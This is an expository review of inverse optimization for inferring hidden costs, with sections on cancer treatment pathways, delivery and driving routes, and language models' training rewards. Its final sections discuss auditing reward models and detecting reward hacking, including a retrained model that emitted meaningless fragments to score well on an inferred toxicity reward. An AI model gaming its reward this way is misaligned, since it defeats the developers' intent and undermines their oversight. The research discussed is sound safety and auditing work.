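The recommendations also depend on earlier events. In the same group, a patient should have radiotherapy if the surgeon removed only part of the breast, or if the removed tissue had cancer cells at its edge. Otherwise radiotherapy counts as a deviation. A flat network cannot express this rule, because each arc has the same cost however the patient reached it. A separate network for each combination of circumstances could express it, but scores from different networks would not be comparable.

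The researchers instead nested networks inside one another. The whole journey contains phases such as diagnosis and surgery. A phase can contain alternatives that depend on the patient's condition, each alternative contains encounters such as imaging, and each encounter contains single activities. For example, the phase after surgery has two alternatives, and the result of the patient's surgery determines which one she enters. Radiotherapy is mandatory in one and a deviation in the other.

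Viewed from the level above, each part behaves like a single node whose cost is that of the cheapest route through it. For every reference route at every level, the method requires

cost of the links between parts + cheapest cost of each part visited = cheapest cost of the network at that level + gap.

The minimum costs are all differences between node potentials, so these equations are linear, and the two stages work as they did for the flat network.

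Suppose that diagnosis consists of imaging and a biopsy, whose lowest-cost routes cost 2 and 1, and that the links cost 1 in total. A route that visits both parts then costs at least 4. If another route through diagnosis costs 3, the choice to visit both parts has a gap of 1. If a patient visits both and also takes a detour within imaging that adds 2 to the cost, the total gap is 3. An official can see that 1 comes from the choice of parts and 2 from the detour.

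Nesting also reduces the number of reference routes needed, because the routes between encounters and within them are added rather than multiplied. Instead of 32 complete routes, the diagnosis phase needs four reference routes between encounters and no more than four within any one encounter. However, nesting loses some detail about order. The researchers sort each patient's activities into a predefined sequence before placing them on the network, so the costs cannot penalise two activities in the same encounter for happening in the wrong order.

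They applied the method to 47,312 patients, inferring the costs from those diagnosed from 2010 to 2012 and testing them on the 28,041 diagnosed from 2013 to 2016. Treatment depends on the size and spread of the tumour and on two markers, the oestrogen receptor (ER) and the protein HER2, so each subgroup has its own reference routes and costs. The survival analysis covers only women and excludes patients who died within 15 months of diagnosis. The hazard ratios below are adjusted and are for a 0.1 increase in the score.

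| Subgroup | Test patients | Died within four years | Hazard ratio | Hazard ratio, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: no spread to lymph nodes, ER+, HER2− | 13,718 | 4.0% | 0.70 (0.66 to 0.74) | 0.83 (0.52 to 1.33) |
| 3: limited spread to lymph nodes, ER+, HER2− | 4,403 | 5.0% | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.75) | 0.60 (0.31 to 1.16) |
| 4: early, ER−, HER2− | 2,520 | 10.0% | 0.59 (0.53 to 0.66) | 0.69 (0.37 to 1.29) |
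| 5: very small tumour, HER2+ | 1,313 | 2.2% | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.82) | 1.05 (0.61 to 1.81) |
| 6: other early, HER2+ | 2,198 | 6.6% | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) | 0.61 (0.34 to 1.11) |
| 7: locally advanced, HER2+ | 971 | 14.8% | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.99) | 1.34 (0.57 to 3.13) |
| 8: locally advanced, ER−, HER2− | 501 | 42.1% | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.90) | 1.01 (0.46 to 2.21) |
| 9: locally advanced, ER+, HER2− | 2,417 | 14.5% | 0.77 (0.69 to 0.86) | 0.72 (0.37 to 1.40) |

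Higher concordance was associated with lower mortality in all eight subgroups, but the evidence is stronger in some than in others. Subgroup 5 had only 29 deaths. In subgroup 7, the confidence interval almost reaches 1, which implies a p-value of about 0.04, although the published value is below 0.0001. The covariates include age, other illnesses, income and screening but not the tumour's stage or grade, so the analysis accounts for the cancer's severity only by dividing patients into subgroups.

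In breast cancer, swapping the labels left no significant association in any subgroup, whereas in colon cancer it reversed the association. The intervals also became far wider, in subgroup 2 about eight times as wide as the original on the logarithmic scale. This is probably because the swapped costs gave nearly everyone a similar score, so that a rise of 0.1 became a very large difference. The breast cancer recommendations, too, were compatible with costs that do not reliably predict survival.

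### Sicker patients take different routes

Patients with low scores in the colon cancer study differed from those with high scores before most of their treatment began.

| Third of the test cohort, by score | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Died | 35.9% | 17.0% | 9.3% |
| Mean age | 72.4 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| No other serious illness on record | 74.0% | 84.0% | 88.1% |
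| Emergency surgery | 41.4% | 20.5% | 7.4% |
| Mean days in hospital after surgery | 12.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Most advanced substage | 23.0% | 18.8% | 18.0% |

A patient's health is a confounder because it affects both her route and her chance of survival. For example, a woman whose tumour blocks her bowel may arrive at the emergency department, go into surgery without an endoscopy, and afterwards be too frail for chemotherapy. She loses points for the emergency visit and for the missing endoscopy and chemotherapy. If she dies, her route counts as one with a bad outcome, even if every doctor treated her correctly.

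Extra care causes the same difficulty. After surgery, the average patient in the colon cancer study lost 0.29 points of concordance. Extra scans accounted for 0.16 of this and missing steps for only 0.05. Doctors order more scans when they suspect that a cancer has returned, so a high inferred cost for scans may reflect the cancer's return rather than any effect of the scans. Extra activities were also the main source of lost points in breast cancer. Chan, Forster and colleagues conjecture that these activities reflect other illnesses, or the more frequent care of patients who go on to die. They claim that concordance is correlated with survival, but not that it has a causal effect.

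Besides edit distance, Ieraci and colleagues used a plain count of the recommended steps that each patient received, which ignores extra steps. When they excluded patients who had received non-curative treatment, the count no longer predicted survival in stage III (hazard ratio 1.02, 0.94 to 1.10), but edit distance still did (0.74, 0.70 to 0.78). This suggests that extra steps account for much of the association between edit distance and survival. However, their model also adjusts for the number of chemotherapy treatments, and patients missed chemotherapy more often than any other step, so the adjustment would have weakened the count's association with survival in any case. They warn that low concordance does not imply poor care, since a patient may refuse chemotherapy, be unfit for it or die before it can start.

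The same pattern appears when the recommendations come from software. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review, describes two studies of colorectal cancer in which patients whose treatment matched a program's advice lived longer. In one of them, treatment matched the advice less often for patients with advanced disease, who also had shorter survival, and the reviewers point to possible confounding.

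### How far the researchers' replies go

Chan, Eberg and colleagues anticipated much of this. Testing the costs on later patients guards against overfitting to the 763 patients from 2010. But it cannot detect confounding, because both cohorts come from the same health system. If frail patients missed chemotherapy in both 2010 and 2014, costs that reflect frailty will predict survival in both years. The covariates remove some of this confounding, but administrative records do not contain everything a surgeon notices about a patient.

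To find out how strong a hidden influence would have to be, the researchers simulated a yes-or-no trait, such as a habit of seeking medical help early, that makes both concordance and survival more likely. In one scenario, 10% of the survivors in the middle third had the trait. The association then lost its significance only if the trait was five to ten times as common among survivors as among the deceased, and ten times as common in each third as in the one below. The trait would therefore be present in 1% of survivors in the lowest third and all survivors in the highest.

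No single trait is likely to be so unevenly spread. But patients can be more or less frail, and several weaker influences can act together. The simulation also tests only when the association would stop being statistically significant, and in a sample of 4,242 even a weak association can be significant. A less unevenly spread trait could therefore account for part of the association, and the simulated hazard ratio did move towards 1 as the trait became more unevenly spread.

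They also reply that they set out to measure a health system, and leave clinicians to judge whether a particular departure was justified. On this view, the woman with the blocked bowel should have a low score because she did not follow the recommended route. Adjusting the score for her circumstances, or for overcrowded clinics, would hide what officials need to see.

A comparison of screened and unscreened patients shows how officials might use this. The researchers selected people aged 60 to 79 with the same substage and no other recorded illnesses. Before the first recommended step, the 593 who had never been screened lost an average of 0.060 points, while the 76 who had been screened repeatedly lost 0.029. Emergency visits accounted for about three quarters of the difference, so officials might examine how patients first reach the system. The researchers acknowledge that some of their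 analysis could be done with simple counts, without inverse optimization.

This defence works for the score as a record of departures, but not for the weights on those departures, because the outcome labels helped to set the weights. If the score penalises extra scans partly because dying patients have many of them, a hospital that takes the sickest patients will lose more points per scan than the panel's recommendations alone would justify.

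### Causes of death and verdicts on plans

The colon cancer study counted deaths from any cause. Counting cancer deaths separately gives a rough check on confounding, since better cancer treatment should mainly prevent deaths from cancer. *The Association Between Alignment to the Breast Cancer Optimal Care Pathways* (Hao, Quiroz and colleagues, 2026) did this for 29,591 women in Victoria, Australia. The study checked whether each woman's treatment followed one of seven recommended sequences within the recommended times, but did not infer any costs.

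Women whose treatment did so had a 23% lower risk of dying from breast cancer (14% to 31%) and a 34% lower risk of dying from any cause (29% to 40%). The intervals overlap slightly, but if cancer treatment alone were responsible, the reduction should be larger for breast cancer deaths. Hao and colleagues suggest that some confounding remains, or that these women also receive better care for other conditions. When they excluded women whose cancer stage or subtype was missing from the records, the association with breast cancer deaths was no longer significant.

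They also kept women who died early in the analysis. A woman has to live long enough to follow a pathway, so a simple comparison would credit the pathway with the time she had already survived. To avoid this immortal time bias, they counted each woman as not following the pathway until her treatment met the criteria. Inverse methods that use outcome labels face the same problem, because a patient may die before completing a route.

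Clinicians' verdicts on treatment plans avoid this problem and can also be used to check the results. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) infers the limits of acceptable treatment from past verdicts and compares them with the verdicts on new plans. When fitted on 60% of the patients and tested on the other 40%, the inferred limits averaged between 95% and 100% on every measure of agreement with those verdicts. None of the new plans met all the clinical guidelines, so using the guidelines as the standard would have meant rejecting every plan that the clinicians accepted.

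## Evidence from drivers' routes

Nobody knows the true costs behind a driver's route, and drivers' records contain no outcome as clear as survival. Researchers therefore test inferred costs by how well they predict routes left out of the fitting. Inverse methods predict these routes well, even on real roads, but the inferred costs can do so without describing what drivers want. In data from Amazon and Google, some of the predictive success came from how Amazon numbers its delivery zones and from correcting errors in a map.

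### Path-choice models

Transport researchers infer drivers' costs with path-choice models. Zimmermann and Frejinger explain that planners want such a model to run on a city-sized network, to predict well when the network changes, and to yield meaningful quantities such as the value of time. The value of time is the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the fitted weights are 0.2 per minute and 0.5 per euro, a minute is worth 0.4 euros and an hour 24 euros. Doubling both weights leaves this figure unchanged, so a planner can use it without knowing the scale of the costs.

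Many path-choice models treat each complete path as one option. A city has too many paths to list, and the analyst can't see which ones a driver considered, so the estimates may be biased. Recursive models don't need a list of paths because they treat a route as a series of choices, one arc at a time.

In a recursive model, each arc's cost is an average plus a random part that the driver learns when she reaches the junction where the arc begins. She always makes the best choice given what she knows, and her choices look noisy only because the analyst can't see the random part. With a standard distribution for that part, the model predicts the same choices as maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in 2008. The same fitted costs can therefore describe either drivers who make mistakes or drivers who know something the analyst doesn't.

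A route finder for Swedish forestry instead used reference routes that hauliers and forest companies had agreed were good. Inverse optimization set the road weights to match those routes. The weights describe that agreement, so they can be right even if no single driver would have chosen them.

### Delivery routes with quality labels

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers visit their delivery stops. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which come from routes driven in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. The training set had 6,112 routes, and the organisers tested the competitors' methods on another 3,072. The average training route had 148 stops and took about eight hours.

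The forward problem here is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the lowest-cost tour that visits every stop once and returns to the depot. An arc cost is the cost of going directly from one stop to the next.

Every training route has a quality label, with 2,718 rated high, 3,292 medium and 102 low. Amazon based the labels on features of the route, delivery defects, and measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The labels therefore partly reflect outcomes, and a route might get a lower rating for a failed delivery that had nothing to do with the order of the stops. All the test routes are high quality. The data do not identify the drivers, so an analyst can't estimate a driver's expertise from that driver's other routes.

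The competition scored a predicted tour by

score = D × P / n,

where D measures how far the order of stops departs from the driver's, n is the number of edits needed to turn one tour into the other, and P is the total penalty for those edits, based on travel times. A perfect match scores 0. Since P/n is the average penalty per edit, confusing two neighbouring stops costs little.

The winners' paper, *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021), computes quick tours and adds rules based on past routes. It does not infer arc costs. The table shows scores on 1,107 high-quality training routes without failed deliveries.

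| Predicted tour | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Quickest tour | 0.070 |
| Quickest tour that finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| The same, following patterns in the zone codes | 0.028 |
| The same, also using the zone order of a similar past route | 0.020 |
| Quickest tour that follows the driver's own zone order | 0.005 |

The drivers' tours took 12.9% more travel time than the quickest ones, so travel time alone does not explain them. The last row shows that most of the remaining difficulty is in predicting the order of the zones, which are small planning areas that Amazon defines.

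### Learning costs between zones

Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, applied inverse optimization to the same data. Amazon had altered the coordinates of individual stops to protect customers' privacy, which makes preferences between stops hard to learn. They therefore inferred a cost for going from each zone to each other zone, separately for each depot. The costs start as straight-line distances between zone centres. The algorithm then takes one driver's route at a time:

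1. It temporarily adds 1 to the cost of every arc the driver used and subtracts 1 from every other arc.
2. It solves the travelling salesman problem with these altered costs.
3. It lowers the original cost of arcs that only the driver used, and raises the cost of arcs that only the computed tour used.

The temporary change puts the driver's route at a disadvantage, so the fitted costs have to favour it by a margin. Zero costs would fit every route perfectly under the suboptimality loss, but they don't with this change. To predict a new tour, the method finds the lowest-cost order of zones, then a quick order of stops that follows that zone order.

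A general version of the method scored 0.0535 on the official test routes, which would have placed it 11th among the 48 finalists. A version tailored to routing scored 0.0302, enough for second place. The tailored version uses a different fitting algorithm and adds fixed penalties for leaving a group of zones with similar codes and for jumping between codes that are far apart.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues chose these penalties after studying the drivers' routes. Each penalty is at least 1, while the inferred costs start far below 1 because they are distances in degrees of latitude and longitude. The penalties therefore largely determine the order, and the inferred costs matter mainly when tours have the same penalties. The improvement from 0.0535 to 0.0302 is better evidence that the researchers understood the zone codes than that inverse optimization uncovered the drivers' preferences.

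Even the tailored version put about 32% of zones in the wrong position. The score remained low because the misplaced zones were usually close to the right ones. That accuracy is good enough for planning deliveries, but an analyst who wants to know why a driver prefers to visit one zone before another would need the order to be right.

### Whose preferences the routes show

Cook and colleagues point out that Amazon's drivers receive a computed tour and adjust it as they go, and that Amazon did not release the computed tours. They suspect that the overall shape of a route comes from Amazon's software and the local changes from the driver. The demonstrator is then the company and the driver together, and the data don't show which of them made a given choice.

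Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) provide further evidence for this in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*. Their model learns which zone code tends to follow which. The same code can refer to different places. Zone A-1.2D, for example, lies near longitude −118 on one route and −122 on another. The model treats both as the same zone. In early experiments, training separate models for different locations made little difference. The method scored 0.0374 on the official test.

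A driver's knowledge of parking and traffic applies to particular streets. If that knowledge explained most of the order in which drivers visit zones, a model that cannot distinguish places hundreds of miles apart should predict badly. The zone codes probably predict well because Amazon's software, or the way its warehouses load the vans, follows them. If Amazon renumbered its zones, a model based on the codes could fail even if drivers' preferences stayed the same.

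It is equally hard to tell how much drivers care about delivery deadlines. On the 1,107 routes, drivers missed 647 delivery windows, only slightly fewer than the 667 to 695 missed by computed tours that ignored the windows. This does not necessarily mean that drivers care little about being late, because most stops had no deadline that could affect the route, and the routes may also reflect priorities built into the planning software.

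*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) describes a driver's route with a travel time of 177 minutes, compared with 174.5 for a similar tour. It suggests that drivers or planners may have found the longer route safer or easier, and warns that matching preferences does not necessarily minimise cost. A company that wants cheaper deliveries therefore needs to know which detours have a good reason to decide well how far to imitate its drivers.

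### What the quality labels added

None of the three methods tested on the official routes used low-quality routes as examples of what to avoid. The table shows how each treated the labels.

| Method | Treatment of labels | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | High, medium and low routes weighted 2, 1.5 and 1 when choosing a similar past route | 0.0248 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues | No special treatment described | 0.0302 |
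| Wu and colleagues | Low routes dropped, high and medium treated alike | 0.0374 |

The methods differ in too many other ways for these scores to show which treatment is best. Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences in last mile* by training the same method on different sets of routes. They estimated the probability p of going from one zone to another by counting how often drivers did so, then set the arc cost to −log p. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the tour with the lowest total cost is also the most probable one. A second version combined these costs with distances, using weights learned from the routes.

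They had no access to the official test, so they held back a fifth of the training data for testing. The scores below are for the order of zones, and lower is better.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Zone frequencies only | Frequencies and distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,174 | 0.0422 | 0.0317 |
| High and medium | 4,808 | 0.0371 | 0.0291 |
| High, medium and low | 4,890 | 0.0374 | 0.0289 |

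Adding medium-quality routes improved both versions, but adding the 82 low-quality ones made almost no difference. Canoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to having more data. This is plausible because Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' score also improved with more data, from 0.0334 with a fifth of the routes to 0.0302 with all of them.

However, more than half of Canoy and colleagues' test routes were of medium quality, so training on medium-quality routes could have helped simply because the method was tested mostly on such routes. A test on high-quality routes alone, with equal numbers of high- and medium-quality routes for training, would separate the effect of quality from that of quantity.

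The labels may also have little to do with the order of zones. Jumps forward of three or more zones made up 0.071% of moves on high-quality routes, 0.073% on medium ones and 0.053% on low ones. Canoy and colleagues take the slight difference between high and medium as support for penalising such jumps, but the share was lowest on low-quality routes. That low share may be due to chance, as there were only 102 low-quality routes. Either way, the Amazon data can't show whether bad examples are useful when there are many of them and their faults are visible in the route.

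### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a much larger study, with 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, on a network of about 200 million road segments. The researchers had no quality labels. They discarded bad demonstrations by removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. This filter is crude because it could remove the trip of a driver who took a long road for the view along with that of a driver who got lost.

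The reward depends on travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and other features of each road. The largest version also has a separate adjustment for every road segment. The researchers tested this version with several behavioural models in nine metropolitan areas and counted how often the best route under the inferred reward matched the driver's route exactly. The methods in the first two rows use no inferred reward.

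| Method | Exact matches, driving |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Exact optimality | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1% |
| Mixed model | 50.3% |

The mixed model assumes that a driver weighs all paths over a limited number of steps, with some randomness, and considers only the best path beyond that. It worked best with ten steps. Worldwide, it raised exact matches from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested only in the nine areas, the improvement was 24.1%.

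The three noisy models' scores differ by less than half a percentage point, although the models make different assumptions about how people choose. These assumptions can matter a great deal when recovering the reward, but here they hardly affect the predictions. An analyst therefore can't conclude from the best score that drivers plan ten steps ahead.

The separate adjustments for each road segment helped more. With the maximum-entropy model, a reward based only on a weighted sum of road features exactly matched 45.2% of routes, and one with an adjustment for each segment matched 49.2%. But the second reward gave much worse estimates of how likely the drivers' actual routes were, scoring 26.7 compared with 4.4 for the simpler reward on a measure where lower is better. Adding a neural network to the adjustments lowered this score to 2.9 and raised exact matches to 50.1%.

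Some of these adjustments correct errors in the map rather than describe drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-tuned costs favoured a long, narrow detour. The fitted model gave the gated segment a large positive adjustment, which cancelled the error and improved the directions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rewards they infer will not reflect users' true preferences, despite their efforts to remove bad routes.

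All the trips also come from people who were using the app's navigation. Many were probably following its suggestions, so their routes partly reflect how the app already scored routes. The Nottingham correction presumably depended on people who ignored the suggested detour.

### Drivers who err and drivers who want something else

Hasada and Honma dealt with differing tastes by estimating separate values for each group of tourists. Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork (2025), in *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems*, allow each observed route to have its own costs, without data on who drove it. One neural network compresses the route into a few numbers, and another turns those numbers into a cost for every arc. A standard algorithm then computes the lowest-cost route. Training adjusts both networks to make the computed routes resemble the observed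 ones, using a Fenchel-Young loss with random changes to the costs.

The method places routes with similar inferred costs close together, so an analyst can look for groups of drivers and predict how each group would make a new trip. Lahoud and colleagues apply it to taxi and ship routes and to artificial networks, including one where three simulated travellers have different arc costs.

The method assumes that every observed route is optimal under its own costs. It therefore attributes all differences between routes to drivers' preferences, even when a mistake caused them. On the five-arc network, the driver who has never heard of AB takes S-A-E, and so does one who knows AB but hates narrow lanes. Because their routes are identical, the method assigns both drivers the same costs, under which AB is not worth taking. Those costs are correct only for the second driver. A sign pointing to AB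 would change only the first driver's route.

Lahoud and colleagues also suggest using the method to detect outliers and to clean up routes by removing uncommon patterns. This works if errors are rare and good routes are common. But if most drivers don't know about AB, the few who take it will look like outliers, and the method may replace their shortcut with the more common detour.

Several trips by the same driver could help distinguish the two explanations. A driver who dislikes narrow lanes should avoid them everywhere, while one who doesn't know the lanes should miss them mainly in unfamiliar districts. This test requires records that link trips to drivers, which the Amazon data lack. Even with such records, the analyst would be assuming that a driver's tastes stay the same across districts while their knowledge varies.

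### When the roads change

The Google study split two weeks of trips into training and test sets by date, so most test trips were on roads that also appeared in the training trips. This is a sensible test for an app that has to give directions next week, but it gives little evidence of what drivers would do if a busy bridge closed.

After a closure, drivers move to roads that few of them used before, so the data contain the least information about the costs of those roads. The method of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues changes the cost of a link between two zones only if a driver or a computed tour uses it. Otherwise, the link keeps its starting cost, the straight-line distance. Google's researchers started from the hand-tuned penalties and discouraged unnecessary adjustments to single segments. In both cases, forecasts for the detour would depend heavily on the starting costs, even if the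 inferred costs had predicted every ordinary trip correctly.

Google's researchers tested their regional models outside the regions where they were trained, and the models predicted less well there. The researchers interpret this as evidence that drivers' preferences vary from place to place. But the models may also have learned regional errors in the map, or relationships that hold only on the roads of one region. If drivers in one city avoid unpaved roads because those roads flood, a model without data on flooding would learn a penalty for unpaved roads and apply it in a dry city too.

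A stronger test would fit the costs to trips made before a closure or a new toll, then use them to predict trips made afterwards. Drivers need time to learn about a change, so their first detours may reflect ignorance, and their choices a month later would be better evidence of what they want. Costs that predict both the ordinary trips and these later ones would be more likely to describe drivers' preferences, at least for the roads that the closure forced them to compare.

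## Evidence from language models with a known training reward

Researchers can choose a language model's training reward, infer a reward from the model's outputs and compare the two, which they cannot do with a driver. In these tests, inverse methods have recovered much of the reward when it concerned something visible in a short text, such as insults. The tests provide much less evidence about objectives that a model pursues over long tasks. Even a perfect match would identify only the training reward, which may differ from the objective the model pursues.

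### How a reward changes a model's outputs

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it to imitate text. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model answers prompts, a separate reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. To keep the text readable, they penalise drift from the earlier model, the baseline. If α is the strength of this penalty and R the reward, the best possible model gives output o to prompt p with probability

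trained(o | p) = baseline(o | p) × exp(R(p, o)/α) / Z(p),

where Z(p) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum-entropy model of earlier sections, except that it starts from the baseline's habits instead of treating all options alike.

Suppose a baseline model answers a rude question civilly 60% of the time and with an insult 40% of the time. The civil answer has a reward 2 higher than the insult, and α is 1. Training multiplies the odds of a civil answer by e², from 1.5 to about 11, so insults fall to 8%. An analyst who sees both models can divide the trained model's odds by the baseline's and take the logarithm to recover the reward difference of 2.

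Misspecifying the behavioural model is less of a concern here than with people, for whom the model is a guess, because the training procedure approximately imposes it, although real training stops short of the optimum. The usual ambiguities of scale and shift remain, since the outputs determine only R/α, up to a constant added to every answer to the same prompt. Comparing the trained model with the baseline also shows only what training changed. If both models flatter users equally often, the inferred reward will neither favour nor penalise flattery, however often they do it.

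### Reconstructing a toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a reward from an automated toxicity classifier. They then paired non-toxic outputs of the trained model with toxic outputs of the baseline, and fitted a reward that scores the non-toxic ones higher by a wide margin. This fitted reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a text inside the baseline model.

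On 500 online comments, half of them toxic, the inferred reward classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. The 84.2% figure is not entirely consistent with an appendix, where the smaller model's reward correctly classified only 50% of the toxic test comments and 99.2% of the others, which would make the accuracy about 75%.

Both inferred rewards agreed with the human labels slightly better than the training classifier did. This is welcome in a toxicity detector, but a faithful reconstruction would have repeated the classifier's mistakes. Changing the comments exposes larger differences:

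| Change to a comment | Training reward | Inferred, 70M | Inferred, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a polite passage | 5.21 → 5.28 | 14.29 → 6.62 | 18.28 → 7.75 |
| Remove an insult from the end | 1.28 → 4.13 | 1.37 → 1.39 | −8.74 → −2.27 |

The scales differ, so only changes within each column are comparable. Rewording hardly affected the training reward but more than halved both inferred ones, and the smaller model's reward barely changed when the insult was removed. These are single examples, but they test the reward more directly than accuracy on a fixed set of comments does.

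A failed training run, which barely changed how toxic the model's outputs were, served as a control. The reward inferred from the 70M model was then right only 50% of the time, so the method depends on a real difference between the two models.

Many rewards fitted equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model over 60 passes of fitting. Among eight versions with similarly high performance, some gave toxic text large penalties and others gave harmless text large bonuses. They regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits her purpose, but it is a limitation for an auditor who wants to know which reward shaped the model.

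They also retrained the baselines with the inferred rewards. On a standard set of prompts, the original training had lowered the smaller model's probability of a toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and retraining with the inferred reward lowered it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had only lowered it from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the 22.3% reached with the inferred reward is weak evidence that the reward works. Yet the reward inferred from the larger model was the more accurate one, which may be due more to how well a larger model represents text than to what this one learned in training.

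A smaller experiment used sentences such as "The neighbour is horrible" and varied the numbers of toxic and harmless examples. Adding toxic examples improved the inferred reward, but adding more harmless ones to a fixed set of toxic ones made it worse, probably because the harmless examples were too similar to add information.

### The Alignment Auditor, step by step

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, several of whom worked on the Pythia study, replace the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. They use models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and their procedure for toxicity is as follows:

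1. They train a baseline model against a toxicity classifier. On high-risk prompts, between 12% and 26% of the baselines' outputs were toxic, and training cut this to 2% or less in most models.
2. The baseline and the trained model each continue the same prompts for about 20 tokens.
3. The baseline's internal representation turns each output o into a list of numbers φ(o). The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights θ.
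4. Each weight starts with a normal distribution centred on zero. The method assumes that the trained model's output is the better of each pair with a probability that rises with the difference in reward, as in the logit model. Bayes' rule then shifts belief towards weights that make the observed pairs likely.
5. The researchers split the pairs into five rounds. The distribution after one round is the starting point for the next.
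6. They retrain the baseline using the average weights from the final distribution, and compare the result with a model trained on the true reward.

They repeated the inference with a reward model for helpfulness. The table gives results for two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The second row is the AUROC, the probability that the inferred reward ranks a random good text above a random bad one, where 0.5 is chance.

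| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the expected order | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A pair is in the expected order if the trained model's output gets the higher inferred reward, even if that output isn't the less toxic one. If at most 26% of baseline outputs were toxic, a reward that detected only clear toxicity would order those pairs correctly and the rest at chance, for a total of at most about 63%. A result of 75% suggests that the inferred reward also responds to subtler differences, possibly in mild hostility or style. The figures for single texts are better evidence about toxicity, and they improve markedly with the larger model.

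Helpfulness barely improved. One likely reason is that the reward depends only on the output, not the prompt. "Paris" is a good answer to one question and useless for most others, so no weighting of the output's features could capture the difference. Toxicity is easier because an insult is usually recognisable without seeing the prompt.

The auditor also knows from the procedure which output in each pair is supposed to be better. An outside investigator with unsorted logs wouldn't know this and might not have access to the baseline.

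### When the inferred reward is optimised

Retraining is a harder test because it pushes the model towards outputs that neither model had produced before. When retrained with the reward from the first round, the 1B model produced meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not want. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the outputs were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

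Accuracy on pairs would not have revealed the problem. When Bou and colleagues compared a single round of inference with five, the single-round reward put 76.0% of pairs in the expected order and the five-round reward 75.2%. Two rewards can agree on ordinary outputs and differ greatly on unusual ones, just as two sets of arc costs can produce the same routes until a road closes.

The retraining test is still evidence only of predictive recovery. Bou and colleagues describe the result as recovering the model's true objective, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

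### What a narrowing distribution shows

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the distribution over weights, and they treat its shrinkage across rounds as evidence that the objective is becoming identifiable. They add that an expansion would reveal conflicting data or a misspecified reward. But with their prior and likelihood, the distribution can't expand. At the best fit, the spread of each weight satisfies

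1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + a non-negative amount from each pair.

Every pair therefore reduces the variance or leaves it unchanged, even if the pairs contradict one another or the reward has the wrong form. Suppose developers reward politeness, polite answers tend to be longer, and the auditor's features include length but not politeness. Each new pair will make her more certain of the weight on length, even though training did not reward length.

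Splitting the data into rounds adds no information either. Under Bayes' rule, five updates, each on a different fifth of the pairs, give the same distribution as one update on all of them. The logarithm of the volume was −196 after one round and −897 after five. This gap must come from extra data or from the approximate calculation, which runs for another 3,000 steps each round.

The gap is also smaller than it sounds, because it is spread over many weights. The 1B model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, and the reward has one weight for each. The gap means that the typical weight's standard deviation was about 16% smaller. If both models started from the same prior, the weights are on average less tightly constrained in the 8B model than in the 1B model. The 8B model's log-volume is lower (−1,285 compared with −897), but it covers 4,096 weights.

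The distribution is more useful for flagging unfamiliar texts. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords, the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from how variance is calculated, since the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the numbers in it. An auditor can still use the variance to flag texts unlike those she has studied, but not to check whether the reward is right for familiar ones.

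### Looking for reward hacking

A model that hacks its reward scores well by definition, so the training score alone won't expose it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer a reward and then look for the parts of it that encourage hacking. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline, and train a neural network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network gives answer i a reward R(i), and the probability that it assigns to answer i is

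exp(R(i)) / (the sum of exp(R(j)) over all five answers).

The baseline's probabilities and Z(p) cancel in this formula. The analyst therefore needs only samples from the two models and not their internal probabilities.

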